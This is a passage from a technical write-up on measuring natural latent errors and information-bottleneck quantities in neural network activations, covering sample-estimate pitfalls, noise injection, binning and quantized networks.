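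Using two token positions as observables has a similar problem. In a decoder-only transformer, the activations at a position depend on that token and all earlier ones. The final activation vector at position 10 identifies the first ten tokens, and so determines the activations at position 5. If these vectors are the two observables, the one at position 5 is an exact natural latent, even in an untrained network. It mediates between the observables because it is a copy of one of them, and each observable determines it on its own.

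### Samples that never repeat

The values so far are correct, but they give no information about training. A plug-in estimate from a finite sample of continuous activations can produce similar values that are wrong.

Suppose a researcher records two activation vectors, X1 and X2, for each of 4,096 samples, and no vector occurs twice. The plug-in estimate treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Each value of X1 appears once, with one value of Λ, so the estimated H(Λ|X1) is zero, and so is H(Λ|X2) for the same reason. Both estimates are zero for every latent, including randomly assigned labels. The stochastic redundancy errors are also zero because they can't exceed the deterministic ones.

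The mediation error also has a simple form. Within the sample, X2 identifies X1, so everything still unknown about X1 given Λ counts as shared information:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X1|Λ) = log2 4096 − H(Λ) = 12 − H(Λ) bits.

A constant latent has an estimated mediation error of 12 bits. A label with eight equally common classes has an entropy of 3 bits, so its error is 9 bits. This is log2 512, the number of bits needed to identify one of the 512 samples in a class. A raw activation vector is different for every sample and has an entropy of 12 bits, so its mediation error is zero. Its redundancy errors are also zero, so by these estimates it is a perfect natural latent, as would be a unique serial number from 1 to 4,096 for each sample.

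The estimates can reverse which errors are zero. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent noise, and each label is the roll of an eight-sided die. The true mediation error is zero, and the true redundancy errors are 3 bits, because neither X1 nor X2 carries any information about the label. The plug-in estimates are 9 bits and zero. Increasing only the sample size, to 8,192, would raise the estimated mediation error to 10 bits. Shuffling the labels of a real dataset wouldn't change the estimates.

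Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that outside synthetic examples, researchers customarily replace the unknown data distribution with the distribution in the dataset. If the 4,096 samples were the only possible inputs, and both activation vectors identified the input, the same numbers would be exact for any label that depends only on the input. Practically any weights would also give these numbers.

### The exact sum of two inputs

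With continuous inputs, even the exact mediation error can be infinite. Let X1 and X2 be independent standard normal inputs, and let Λ be their exact sum, which a linear neuron computes if both weights are 1. Suppose we know that the sum is 1.3. X2 could still be any real number, but if we learn that X1 is 0.5, we know that X2 is exactly 0.8. The information gained is unlimited, so the mediation error I(X1;X2|Λ) is infinite.

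The stochastic redundancy errors are also infinite, because X1 and the sum together determine X2 exactly. But a constant latent has no errors here, because the inputs are already independent.

An infinite error correctly shows that the sum isn't a natural latent, but it doesn't show how far the sum is from being one. If the weight on X2 is one millionth, the neuron is almost a copy of X1, yet the mediation error is still infinite, whereas it would be zero if the weight were exactly zero.

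The number of neurons can matter more than the weights. For example, suppose a layer of tanh neurons reads ten independent normal inputs, five in X1 and five in X2. With one to nine neurons, the mediation error is infinite for almost all weights, because the activations leave the inputs uncertain but impose an exact equation relating X1 and X2. With ten or more neurons, the activations determine every input, and the error is zero.

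A continuous latent can have finite errors if noise separates it from the observables. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives an example with 24 noisy measurements of one quantity, whose variance is 0.2 given one measurement and 1/97 given all of them. The ratio of these variances is 19.4, so the redundancy error of a single measurement is ½·log2(19.4), or 2.14 bits. In a noiseless network, no such noise separates an activation from the input.

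### Why entropy doesn't work for a continuous latent

The 2.14 bits in that example is a stochastic redundancy error. The deterministic error, H(Λ|Xi), is infinite even there. As Amjad and Geiger point out, the entropy of any variable that isn't discrete is infinite. An observable that narrows the latent to a small interval still leaves infinitely many digits unknown.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* says that a thousand rolls determine the bias of a die only "to reasonable precision", and the error depends largely on the precision chosen. For example, if every bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand, 1,000 flips leave about 2.3 bits of uncertainty about the bias rounded to two decimal places and about 5.6 bits at three decimal places. The uncertainty keeps growing with every further digit.

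The deterministic redundancy error of a continuous latent is normally infinite. The main exception is a latent that is an exact function of the observable, which has an error of zero. A continuous latent can have a small but nonzero error only if it takes some exact values with high probability and its other values are also discrete. This is a serious problem for the theory because its interesting cases are all approximate.

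Differential entropy, written h, looks like an obvious replacement. It is the average of −log2 p, where p is the probability density rather than the probability, and it is finite for most continuous distributions. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, it is

h = ½·log2(2πeσ²).

This equals 2.05 bits when σ is 1. Measuring the same variable in units a thousand times smaller multiplies σ by 1,000 and adds 9.97 bits. When σ is below about 0.24, h is negative. A tester could therefore meet any error threshold by rescaling the latent. An observable that determines the latent exactly gives a differential entropy of minus infinity, so a value of zero does not indicate success.

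The central theorem also fails with differential entropy. Let X1 and X2 be independent and let Λ be constant, so that the mediation error is zero. Let Λ′ be random noise, unrelated to either observable and spread evenly over an interval of length ½. Its differential entropy is log2 ½, or −1 bit, whatever else an observer knows. The theorem's bound would then read

h(Λ′|Λ) ≤ 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 bits,

but the left side is −1 bit. The proof relies on the fact that an observer's remaining uncertainty can't be less than zero, which is true of ordinary entropy only.

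Another approach is to state the conditions entirely in terms of mutual information, as the post *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* does. This removes the problem with differential entropy, since mutual information doesn't depend on units. But the errors for the exact sum are already mutual informations, and they are infinite.

### What changes with a discrete latent

The natural latent conditions resemble I(X;T), the information a whole layer T retains about the input X, which the bottleneck studies measured. I(X;T) is infinite or constant in a noiseless tanh network. However, someone testing for natural latents can choose a latent with only a few values. A latent with eight values has at most 3 bits of entropy, so its redundancy errors can't exceed 3 bits.

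They can also depend on the network. In the earlier example with two independent normal inputs, Λ could instead record only whether the weighted sum is positive. The table compares this latent with the exact sum for three choices of weights. Errors are in bits, and each pair of redundancy errors lists the error for an observer who has seen X1, then for one who has seen X2.

| Weights on X1 and X2 | Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors |
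|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Exact sum | Infinite | Infinite and infinite |
| 1 and 1 | Sign of the sum | 0.44 | 0.72 and 0.72 |
| 3 and 1 | Exact sum | Infinite | Infinite and infinite |
| 3 and 1 | Sign of the sum | 0.28 | 0.33 and 0.95 |
| 1 and 0 | Exact sum | 0 | 0 and infinite |
| 1 and 0 | Sign of the sum | 0 | 0 and 1 |

With equal weights, the probability that the sum is positive given X1 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the average uncertainty about the sign given X1 is 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits. Since the observables are independent and together determine the sign, the mediation error is H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2) − H(Λ) = 0.72 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.44 bits. As the weight on X1 grows relative to the weight on X2, the sign becomes easier to predict from X1 and harder from X2. These errors measure a property of the network and change gradually with its weights.

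Amjad and Geiger propose a similar remedy for the bottleneck, applying a decision rule to the network's output and measuring the information in the resulting class. This information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes. They warn that such a coarse variable gives the same value for many different networks, including some that are much less robust to noise than others.

The mediation error benefits less from a discrete latent. Learning Λ can change the information that the observables share by at most the entropy of Λ:

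I(X1;X2) − H(Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2) + H(Λ).

The mediation error is finite if the observables share a finite amount of information, as two parts of an input often do. But two layers of a noiseless tanh network with continuous inputs share an infinite amount, because the later layer is an exact function of the earlier one. An eight-class label accounts for at most 3 bits of that information, so the mediation error is infinite.

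The redundancy error of a label can also stop depending on the network. If a whole layer's activations identify the input, as in the bottleneck experiment, they keep all of the input's information about the label, so H(Λ|Xi) equals the uncertainty about the label given the input. This is zero even before training if the input determines the label. The table shows which errors remain useful for a latent with few values, assuming tanh neurons.

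| Observables | Latent | Redundancy errors | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts of the input | Sign of an activation | Finite, depend on the weights | Depends on the weights, finite if the parts share finite information |
| Two whole layers, finite list of inputs | Label | Finite, but the same for almost all weights | Finite, but the same for almost all weights |
| Two whole layers, continuous inputs | Label | Finite, can depend on the weights if a layer is narrower than the input | Infinite |

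Even when both errors are finite and depend on the weights, plug-in estimates of them can be far from the true values. In 4,096 samples of the two normal inputs, no value of X1 or X2 would repeat. So with equal weights, the estimated redundancy errors for the sign of the sum would be zero instead of 0.72 bits, and the estimated mediation error would be about 11 bits instead of 0.44.

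## Adding noise to make the quantities finite

Adding a little noise to an exact sum makes its errors finite, because the noise hides all but the sum's first few digits. Suppose a neuron computes X1 + wX2 from two independent standard normal inputs, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to its output. If w is one millionth, the mediation error is less than a billionth of a bit instead of infinite. If w is 1, the error is 2.83 bits. With noise, the errors change gradually with the weights, but they also depend on how much noise is added and where.

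### Noise in the network and noise in the measurement

Noise can be part of a network's operation, so that later layers receive the noisy activations, or a researcher can add it to activations recorded from a noiseless network. In the first case, the errors describe the variables that the network computes with, whereas in the second they describe what an outside observer could learn from the noisy recordings. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) uses networks trained with noise, arguing that when the noise exists only in the measurement, changes in the measured information may be estimation errors.

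Whether the scale of the activations matters also depends on this distinction. In the example from Saxe and colleagues, two networks differed in measured information only because one had a hidden neuron with doubled incoming and halved outgoing weights. If the noise is part of the network, this difference is real, because the halved outgoing weights also halve the noise that reaches the output and so make that network more resistant to noise. If the noise exists only in the recordings, the two networks behave identically and the difference is an estimation artifact.

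Ordinary dropout, which sets each activation to zero with some probability during training, generally leaves the information infinite when inputs are continuous, because the surviving activations keep their exact values. Gaussian dropout instead multiplies each activation by a random number with mean 1. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) prove that this makes the information between the input and a layer finite for smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU, provided that the inputs have a bounded range and a bounded density. An earlier proof covered ReLU. Multiplication adds almost no noise to activations near zero, but the 2026 proof shows that these are too rare to make the total infinite. Dropout is normally turned off after training, so Adilova and colleagues left it on while measuring.

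Other networks draw a layer's activations at random. In the conditional entropy bottleneck, which Adilova and colleagues also studied, the network computes a mean and a variance from each input and samples from the corresponding normal distribution. Language models sample tokens, but their activations are still exact functions of the text so far, apart from rounding, so sampling tokens doesn't solve the problem.

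Even when the information is finite, it can be low for two reasons. In a toy model, Adilova and colleagues gave each class a centre, scattered the encodings of its members around that centre and added noise. The encodings carried little information about the input beyond its class when they formed tight clusters or when the noise was strong. Across about 500 trained models, however, tighter clusters usually went with more information, though the correlation changed sign between training settings. A low mediation error in a noisy network may also come from strong noise rather than from a latent that explains what the observables share.

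### Noisy networks and their estimator

Goldfeld and colleagues wanted the noise to be part of the network's operation, and the noisy network to resemble the networks that people train in practice. The noise also had to blur all directions equally, as bins do, so that the team could relate the results to the earlier binned curves. They therefore added independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation β, to the output of every hidden neuron.

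To check the resemblance, they trained convolutional networks on MNIST from eight random starts at each noise level and counted errors on 10,000 validation images. Networks trained without noise averaged 50 errors, compared with 51 at β = 0.1, 86 at β = 0.2 and 2,200 at β = 0.5. For small β, the networks' internal activations also resembled those of the noiseless network. An appendix explains that they switched the noise off for these tests. The counts therefore show that training with mild noise produces a good ordinary network, but they don't show whether the network classifies equally well with the noise on.

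The choice of β can determine whether a network appears to compress. Goldfeld and colleagues trained one noisy tanh neuron to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. With β = 0.01, the neuron's information about the input rose at first, then fell in two steps as the activations for −3, −1 and 1 merged. The information is 2 bits when all four inputs are distinguishable and 0.81 bits when only the two classes are. With larger β, −3, −1 and 1 were indistinguishable from the start, so the information rose as the two classes separated and did not fall afterward. In a full network with strong noise, the information likewise hardly fell, even though the activations still formed clusters.

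Knowing the noise distribution also makes estimation easier. A noisy layer's distribution is a blurred version of the distribution of its outputs before the noise, and the researcher knows the exact shape of the blur. Goldfeld and colleagues ran many inputs through the network, placed a Gaussian of width β on each output and averaged these Gaussians to approximate the layer's density. They then computed the differential entropy of that density numerically. Running a single input many times with fresh noise gave the entropy that remains when the input is known. The difference between the two entropies, averaged over inputs, is the estimate of I(X;T). For a layer of d neurons with outputs between −1 and 1, the expected error in nats is at most

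(8cᵈ + d·ln(1 + 1/β²)) / (4√n),

where n is the number of samples and c is a constant.

This bound required 4 billion samples for an error of about 0.8 nats, a tenth of the height of one of their plots. They used 4 million, because adding more didn't change the estimates. But they warn in their appendix that no empirical test can detect the estimator's bias, so the estimates could be stable and still be wrong. For β near 0.1 and layers of d ≥ 12 neurons, the least favourable distributions require more than about 2^(0.99d) samples before the bias becomes negligible. Four million samples meet this minimum for layers of up to 22 neurons. A layer of 100 neurons would need about 6 × 10²⁹.

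The same method could estimate the natural latent errors for a discrete latent. Once each observable carries independent Gaussian noise,

I(X1;X2|Λ) = h(X1|Λ) + h(X2|Λ) − h(X1,X2|Λ),

H(Λ|X1) = H(Λ) + h(X1|Λ) − h(X1).

Every differential entropy here is that of a distribution blurred by known noise, but estimating entropy conditional on the latent requires a large sample for each of its values. In their work on dropout networks, Adilova and colleagues had too few examples per class to estimate information given the class.

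### Which way noise moves the errors

Suppose a researcher replaces X1 and X2 with noisy versions, Y1 and Y2. Each Yi depends only on Xi and on noise of its own, which is independent of everything else, and the latent stays the same. Then the mediation error can only fall and the deterministic redundancy errors can only rise:

I(Y1;Y2|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ),

H(Λ|Yi) ≥ H(Λ|Xi).

For the first inequality, Y1 is only X1 with independent noise, so once Λ and X1 are known, Y1 adds no information about X2. Therefore I(Y1;X2|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ), and replacing X2 with Y2 in the same way gives the result. For the second inequality, learning Xi in addition to Yi can't increase the uncertainty about Λ, and once Xi is known, Yi adds no information about Λ. Therefore H(Λ|Yi) ≥ H(Λ|Yi,Xi) = H(Λ|Xi).

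The rule also applies to rounding or binning each observable separately. If the mediation error is 2 bits with noise, it is at least 2 bits in the noiseless network, so the latent fails as a mediator in both. A mediation error near zero with noise doesn't show that the error is small without it. For deterministic redundancy, the error is no larger without noise than with it, so a small error with noise is also small in the noiseless network, but a large one may come entirely from the noise.

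The stochastic redundancy errors follow no such rule. Let X1 and X2 both be exact copies of a fair bit Λ, so that all the errors are zero. Adding noise to X1 alone raises I(Λ;X2|X1), because X2 now carries information about Λ that X1 does not. If noise overwhelms both observables, this error returns to zero, because neither carries any information about Λ. The mediation error and the stochastic redundancy errors are then zero for every latent, so any latent would pass as a stochastic natural latent. Only the deterministic error shows the loss of information, by rising to H(Λ).

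Adding noise to the latent can only lower the stochastic redundancy errors, because the second observable adds less information about a noisy latent, but it can raise or lower the mediation error. It lowers the mediation error of the exact sum from infinity to a finite value. With a coin's bias as the latent, it raises the error from zero, because the noisy bias no longer explains everything that two batches of flips share.

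The direction rule fails if the noise enters in an earlier layer that feeds both observables. Suppose an earlier neuron outputs +1 or −1 according to a fair coin Λ, and two later neurons, X1 and X2, copy its output, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. Once Λ is known, X1 gives no further information about X2, so the mediation error is zero. If the earlier neuron also has noise with the same standard deviation, that noise shifts X1 and X2 together, so X1 helps to predict X2 even when Λ is known. The mediation error rises to 0.21 bits, or to 2.83 bits if the standard deviation of the earlier neuron's noise is ten times larger.

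The two neurons share this noise, so the coin doesn't explain everything they have in common. The rest of their dependence is real if the network normally runs with the noise, but it is an artifact if a researcher injected the noise only to make a measurement. Goldfeld and colleagues' networks have noise in every hidden layer, so two groups of neurons in the third layer share noise from the first two. To use the direction rule on an ordinary network, a researcher should run the network without noise, record both observables, and then add separate noise to each recording.

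Adding noise also does not remove some trivial results. Even when every layer has independent noise, the second layer still mediates exactly between the first and third, whatever the weights are.

### Two Gaussian examples

Two examples show what happens as the noise shrinks. In the first, X1 and X2 are independent standard normal variables, and Λ is their sum plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Two normal variables with correlation ρ share −½·log2(1 − ρ²) bits. For someone who knows the noisy sum, the correlation between X1 and X2 is −1/(1 + σ²), so the mediation error is

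−½·log2(1 − 1/(1 + σ²)²).

Each stochastic redundancy error is ½·log2(1 + 1/σ²).

In the second example, Λ is itself a standard normal variable, and each observable is Λ plus independent noise with standard deviation τ. The mediation error is zero because the noises are independent. The variance of Λ is τ²/(1 + τ²) for someone who has seen one observable and τ²/(2 + τ²) for someone who has seen both. Each stochastic redundancy error is half the logarithm of the ratio:

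½·log2((2 + τ²)/(1 + τ²)).

The table gives the errors in bits. The two redundancy errors are equal in both examples, so it lists only one.

| Noise (σ or τ) | Noisy sum: mediation error | Noisy sum: redundancy error | Variable seen twice: mediation error | Variable seen twice: redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 2.83 | 3.33 | 0 | 0.50 |
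| 0.01 | 6.14 | 6.64 | 0 | 0.50 |
| None | Infinite | Infinite | 0 | 0 |

Once the noise added to the sum is small, making it ten times smaller adds about 3.3 bits to both errors, which is the information in one decimal digit. No noise level gives the true value, because the true value is infinite. At σ = 10, both errors would fall below a threshold of 0.01 bits, but only because there is so much noise that the sum carries just 0.014 bits about X1 and X2 together.

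For the variable seen twice, the redundancy error approaches half a bit as the noise shrinks, then drops to zero when the noise disappears. A second measurement of the same quality roughly halves the remaining variance, and halving the variance of a normal variable reduces its entropy by half a bit, however small the variance was. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a blog post that works out the Gaussian case in full, calls the drop at zero noise a cliff. It finds the same half bit for a die of unknown bias. The bias mediates perfectly between two long runs of rolls, but the second run always doubles the data, so it always adds about half a bit of information about the bias.

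A different latent can't avoid this cost entirely. The post derives an identity that holds for any latent and any two observables:

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

For an exact mediator the last term is zero, so the redundancy errors add up to the information the latent carries about the observables beyond what the observables share with each other. For two normal observables with correlation ρ, this excess is at least log2(1 + ρ) bits, which approaches 1 bit, or half a bit per observable, as ρ approaches 1.

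Accepting some mediation error reduces the redundancy errors. If ρ is 0.8, an exact mediator has a redundancy error of at least 0.42 bits for one of the observables. Allowing 0.05 bits of mediation error reduces this minimum to 0.26 bits. The best balance is 0.16 bits for every error, rising towards 0.21 bits as ρ approaches 1. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, no latent over two such observables could pass.

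### Exact redundancy under Gaussian noise

The entropy of the most informative exactly redundant latent is the Gács–Körner common information, which Péter Gács and János Körner introduced in 1973. The *Gács-Körner Common Information* page in the documentation for the software library dit explains it as a game in which each player sees only their own observable and can't communicate with the others. The players must always write down the same symbol, while making the symbols as varied as possible.

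A small amount of noise can reduce the common information to zero. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"*, a post from June 2026, gives an example in which both observables contain the same fair bit, so the common information is 1 bit. If an independent coin flip replaces one observable's bit 1 percent of the time, the players can no longer be certain of agreeing, and the common information drops to zero, while the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits.

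Independent Gaussian noise on each observable has the same effect, because it makes every pair of values possible. If f1(Y1) always equals f2(Y2), then for any values a and a′ of Y1 and any value b of Y2, both (a, b) and (a′, b) can occur, so f1(a) = f2(b) = f1(a′). So f1 is constant, and so is the latent. For stochastic latents, a theorem cited in the June post shows that a latent with zero stochastic redundancy errors can carry information about the observables only through their Gács–Körner common part. Here that part is constant, so the latent is independent of the observables, though it may still vary.

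A nonzero redundancy error under Gaussian noise is therefore not evidence against a latent. The size of the error is informative, though, and depends heavily on whether the shared variable is discrete. Suppose both observables are copies of a fair bit, written as +1 or −1, with independent Gaussian noise. The deterministic redundancy error is 0.51 bits when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, 0.09 bits at 0.5 and about 0.0001 bits at 0.25. The stochastic errors can't be larger than these. A normal variable observed twice through equally small noise would still have a stochastic error of nearly half a bit.

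Gaussian noise makes exact redundancy impossible because its tails extend to infinity. Uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 would also make the information in a bounded continuous activation finite, but it would never obscure whether an activation was +1 or −1.

### Choosing the size of the noise

**Task performance.** Goldfeld and colleagues suggest choosing the β that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. The errors are then measured on a network that performs at least as well as one without noise. They sometimes used a larger β because smaller noise requires more samples, so the scale partly depended on their sample size. For a network trained without noise, a researcher could use the most noise that doesn't reduce performance. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) disturbed the activations for one of two sentences and asked simple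 comprehension questions. Every model answered perfectly until the noise passed a threshold. Harder questions might have a lower threshold, so errors measured at this scale apply to a particular task and leave out details that the task doesn't need.

**Numerical precision.** Computer arithmetic also adds some noise. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round to different numbers, so the order of addition affects the result. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect by running the same prompts through three language models and changing only the number of prompts processed at once. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the activation vectors typically moved by about 1 percent of their length in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and by half a percent in Gemma-3-4B.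 In float16, which keeps three more binary digits, the change in Llama and Qwen was about one-eighth as large. In 32-bit arithmetic, nearly all the vectors in those two models were identical regardless of how many prompts were processed at once.

These changes altered only 0.076 percent of the prompt classifications made by linear and other simple probes. Rounding noise is therefore a sensible lower limit for the noise in a test, since changing the batch size alters any finer digits. But errors measured at this limit depend on the number format as well as the network. For the noisy sum, reducing the noise by a factor of eight adds 3 bits to the mediation error, and switching from bfloat16 to float16 could reduce it that much without any change to the model. Rounding errors in early layers also affect both observables, so the direction rule doesn't cover them.

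Very small noise also requires an enormous number of samples. In *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*, Gorle and Weissman (2026) studied how a popular estimator, which infers information from the distances between neighbouring samples, behaves on pairs of normal vectors that differ only by a little noise. The estimator is accurate only with far more than 2ᴵ samples, where I is the true information in bits, because otherwise the gaps between samples are too wide to resolve the noise. For ten neurons with 1 percent noise, that means far more than 10²⁰ samples. If the number of samples grows only in proportion to 2ᴵ as the noise shrinks, the estimate's random fluctuations vanish but a fixed bias remains.

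**Changes in the output.** A researcher can also set the noise level by measuring how far an activation can move before the network's output changes. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found regions of activation space in trained transformers within which small changes barely affect the output. Noise small enough to stay within a region removes only detail that later layers largely ignore, so the errors concern distinctions that matter to the network's behaviour. However, randomly initialized models had no such regions, so this method would give trained and untrained networks different noise levels, which alone could cause a difference between their errors.

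The tolerable amount of noise also varies with direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in an early layer of six language models until the response in a late layer crossed a threshold. They had to abandon a single threshold for all directions because, by one measure, the most sensitive direction responded about 70 times as strongly as the least sensitive. The models were more sensitive to directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, than to mixtures of two such directions. Goldfeld and colleagues require noise of equal size in all directions, which will therefore be too strong for some or too weak for others.

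**A curve over many noise levels.** Reporting the errors at many noise levels avoids having to pick one, and the shape of the curve is informative. *α-Mutual Information for the Gaussian Noise Channel* (2026) notes that if a variable is discrete, the information that passes through Gaussian noise levels off at the variable's entropy as the noise shrinks. If the variable is continuous, the information keeps growing, at a rate that *The Loss Floor of Denoising Score Matching* (2026) relates to the variable's information dimension, roughly the number of continuous quantities needed to specify it. If a mediation error rises by 3.3 bits every time the noise becomes ten times smaller, the observables share one continuous quantity that the latent doesn't explain. A rise of 6.6 bits indicates two. If the curve levels off, there is no continuous quantity that both observables reveal exactly and the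 latent leaves unexplained.

As noise increases, the number of shared quantities can be more stable than the amount of shared information. In *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026), the researchers compressed two noisy observations into summaries of increasing size and noted the size at which the estimated information stopped rising. More noise lowered the information, but that size stayed the same over the range they tested.

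For a discrete natural latent, both errors should stay near zero over a range of noise levels that are large enough to hide any continuous detail the observables share within a cluster, but small enough to keep the clusters apart. But a small sample can also make a curve level off. The estimator that Gorle and Weissman studied can't return much more than the logarithm of the sample size. With 4,096 samples, its ceiling is about 11.4 bits when it uses only each sample's nearest neighbour, and its estimates can be badly biased well before they reach that ceiling. Repeating the measurement with a larger sample shows whether the curve levels off at the same height.

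## Dividing activations into discrete values

Binning also makes entropies finite by discarding fine detail instead of adding noise. The resulting errors depend on whether later layers use that detail.

Suppose an experimenter bins a recording of a feedforward network's second layer, which mediates exactly between the first and third. The third layer still depends on the exact activations, so the bin numbers may not explain everything the first and third layers share, and the mediation error can rise above zero. Geiger likewise explains that binned layers can appear to gain information with depth because one layer's bin numbers don't determine the next layer's. If the network itself rounds its activations before passing them on, the rounded second layer still mediates exactly.

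### Who chooses the grid

With **equal-width bins**, a test measures how activations depend on one another at one fixed resolution. If the bins are 0.1 wide, the test treats 0.31 and 0.38 as the same value, but 0.38 and 0.41 as different. The experimenter chooses the width, which may not correspond to anything in the network. Geiger notes that widening the bins has the same effect as shrinking the activations. A change of scale during training can therefore look like a change in the errors.

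**Equal-count bins**, like those of Chelombiev and colleagues, each hold the same share of the sample. They therefore measure whether high values of one neuron go with high or low values of another. The experimenter chooses the number of bins, and the sample determines their edges.

Equal-count bins are useful for a latent because they fix its entropy, at 3 bits for eight bins. Two candidate latents with the same number of bins therefore have equal entropy, and neither can achieve a low redundancy error just by having less. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, a post on the theory, shows that for a given entropy, both kinds of error are lowest for the latent whose mutual information with each observable adds up to the most.

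**Learned codes** replace a whole activation vector with the nearest entry in a list of typical vectors. An experimenter who fits the list after training, for example by clustering, measures which typical vector an activation resembles and chooses how many there are. Some networks use vector quantization, which means they contain such a list and pass only the chosen entry to later layers, so the discrete values are part of the network's own computation.

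A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Counting a feature as present whenever its value is above zero gives a yes-or-no latent, but the threshold comes from the autoencoder rather than the network under study. A rare feature can also have a small redundancy error just because its entropy is low. A feature that is present 1 percent of the time has only about 0.08 bits of entropy, so its redundancy error can't exceed that even if the observables carry no information about it.

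**On-off patterns** are a natural way to divide the activations of ReLU networks, since each neuron outputs either zero or a positive number. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) uses the pattern of active neurons in all layers up to a given one as a discrete state. All inputs with the same pattern pass through the same linear function plus a constant, so there is no bin width to choose. Across 75 small networks, the information these patterns gave about the label correlated closely with estimates from equal-width bins (0.91) and from clusters (0.92). However, the patterns leave out how strongly each neuron is active, which later layers also use.

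This grid can also be too fine for the data. Two architectures had 25 neurons per layer and only 114 test examples, and at the deepest layer the number of distinct patterns reached 90 and 96 percent of the number of examples. The estimate therefore had to be close to the label's full entropy. The remedy was to merge patterns whose linear functions differed by less than a chosen tolerance. This made the estimate depend on the experimenter's choice again. Raising the tolerance from 0.3 to 0.5 changed the estimate by as much as 0.3 bits. In networks with 50 neurons per layer, merging at these tolerances hardly helped, because nearly every pattern had its own linear function.

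**Number formats** have finite precision, so the activations of every real network already lie on a grid. A test on this grid measures the distinctions that later layers could in principle use, but the grid is usually far too fine to be informative. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, while a dataset of a million different prompts has an entropy of only about 20 bits. In the collision search by Nikolaou and colleagues, even the closest pairs of activation vectors from GPT-2 and Gemma 3 models were much further apart than the threshold of one millionth.

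### An exact analysis of quantized networks

When a network trains with very few possible values per neuron, the grid of values is coarse and part of the network itself. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) used such networks in *Information Bottleneck* to revisit the dispute over compression. They kept the 2017 task, with its 4,096 input patterns, and the original layer sizes, and used either tanh or ReLU in the hidden layers. Each activation had 8 bits of precision, or 256 possible values.

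During training, the network rounded each layer's activations to one of 256 evenly spaced values between the layer's lowest and highest activations in that epoch, and passed only the rounded values to the next layer. The weight updates were calculated without rounding. Lorenzen and colleagues trained 50 networks of each type for 8,000 epochs and reached accuracies similar to those of unrounded networks.

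As in 2017, I(X;T) was the entropy of a layer's states across all 4,096 patterns. But this time they were the exact states the network used, so Lorenzen and colleagues didn't have to estimate anything. The table shows where the two phases appeared.

| Network | Layer | Fitting | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | Output | Yes | Yes |
| tanh | Last hidden layer | Yes, with a brief interruption | Yes |
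| tanh | Earlier hidden layers | Almost constant | Almost constant |
| ReLU | Output | Yes | Yes |
| ReLU | Hidden layers | Yes | Very little or none |

Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the original compression result was not an artifact of binning, and that Saxe and colleagues were also right that some networks don't compress. The first conclusion holds for networks that compute with 256 values per neuron, but it doesn't validate the 2017 measurement, which showed compression in hidden layers where the exact analysis showed almost no change. When Lorenzen and colleagues repeated the exact calculation at 32-bit precision, the layers lost almost no information. Coarse arithmetic can therefore cause real compression, but the original networks didn't use it.

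In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) trained low-precision networks, which round their own activations, and binned ordinary, unrounded networks for comparison. With 30 bins, the later layers of an unrounded ReLU network sometimes appeared to gain information about the label. This can't happen when the network does the rounding itself, which is partly why they trained low-precision networks.

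### Exact values can still be uninformative

The earlier tanh layers in the table stayed almost constant because 256 values per neuron give a layer far more possible states than there are input patterns. Even a layer of three neurons has 256³ possible states, about 17 million, for only 4,096 patterns. If every pattern produces a different state, I(X;T) again equals the entropy of the dataset, 12 bits, whatever the weights are and even with no estimation error.

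The natural latent errors have the same problem. If the observables are two such layers and the latent is a balanced yes-or-no label, then for any weights that keep the patterns distinct, the redundancy errors are exactly zero and the mediation error is exactly 11 bits.

Lower precision makes the values more informative. A three-neuron layer with 4 bits per neuron has 4,096 possible states, and Lorenzen and colleagues could distinguish more of the layers in networks with this precision. These networks fitted the task slightly worse, which suggests that a grid coarse enough to show compression may discard detail needed for the task.

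The same thing happened with handwritten digits. A ReLU network that narrowed to two neurons had informative values, which showed clear fitting and a little compression, but it was only about 90 percent accurate. Most networks without such a narrow layer reached about 95 percent or more. In the two that never narrowed, a small convolutional network and one with ten neurons in every hidden layer, the information stayed almost constant at its maximum.

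For the digits, the values are exact only for the dataset, because the calculation treats its images as the only possible ones. They may be poor estimates for digits in general. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that eight neurons with 8 bits each have about 10^19 possible states, and that a reliable estimate for digits in general could require about 10^35 images. They acknowledge that a layer may use far fewer states, but nobody knows in advance whether it does.

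### Binning the latent

The effect of binning on a natural latent test depends on whether the experimenter bins the observables or the latent. Binning each observable separately shifts the errors in the same direction as noise does, so the mediation error can only fall and the deterministic redundancy errors can only rise.

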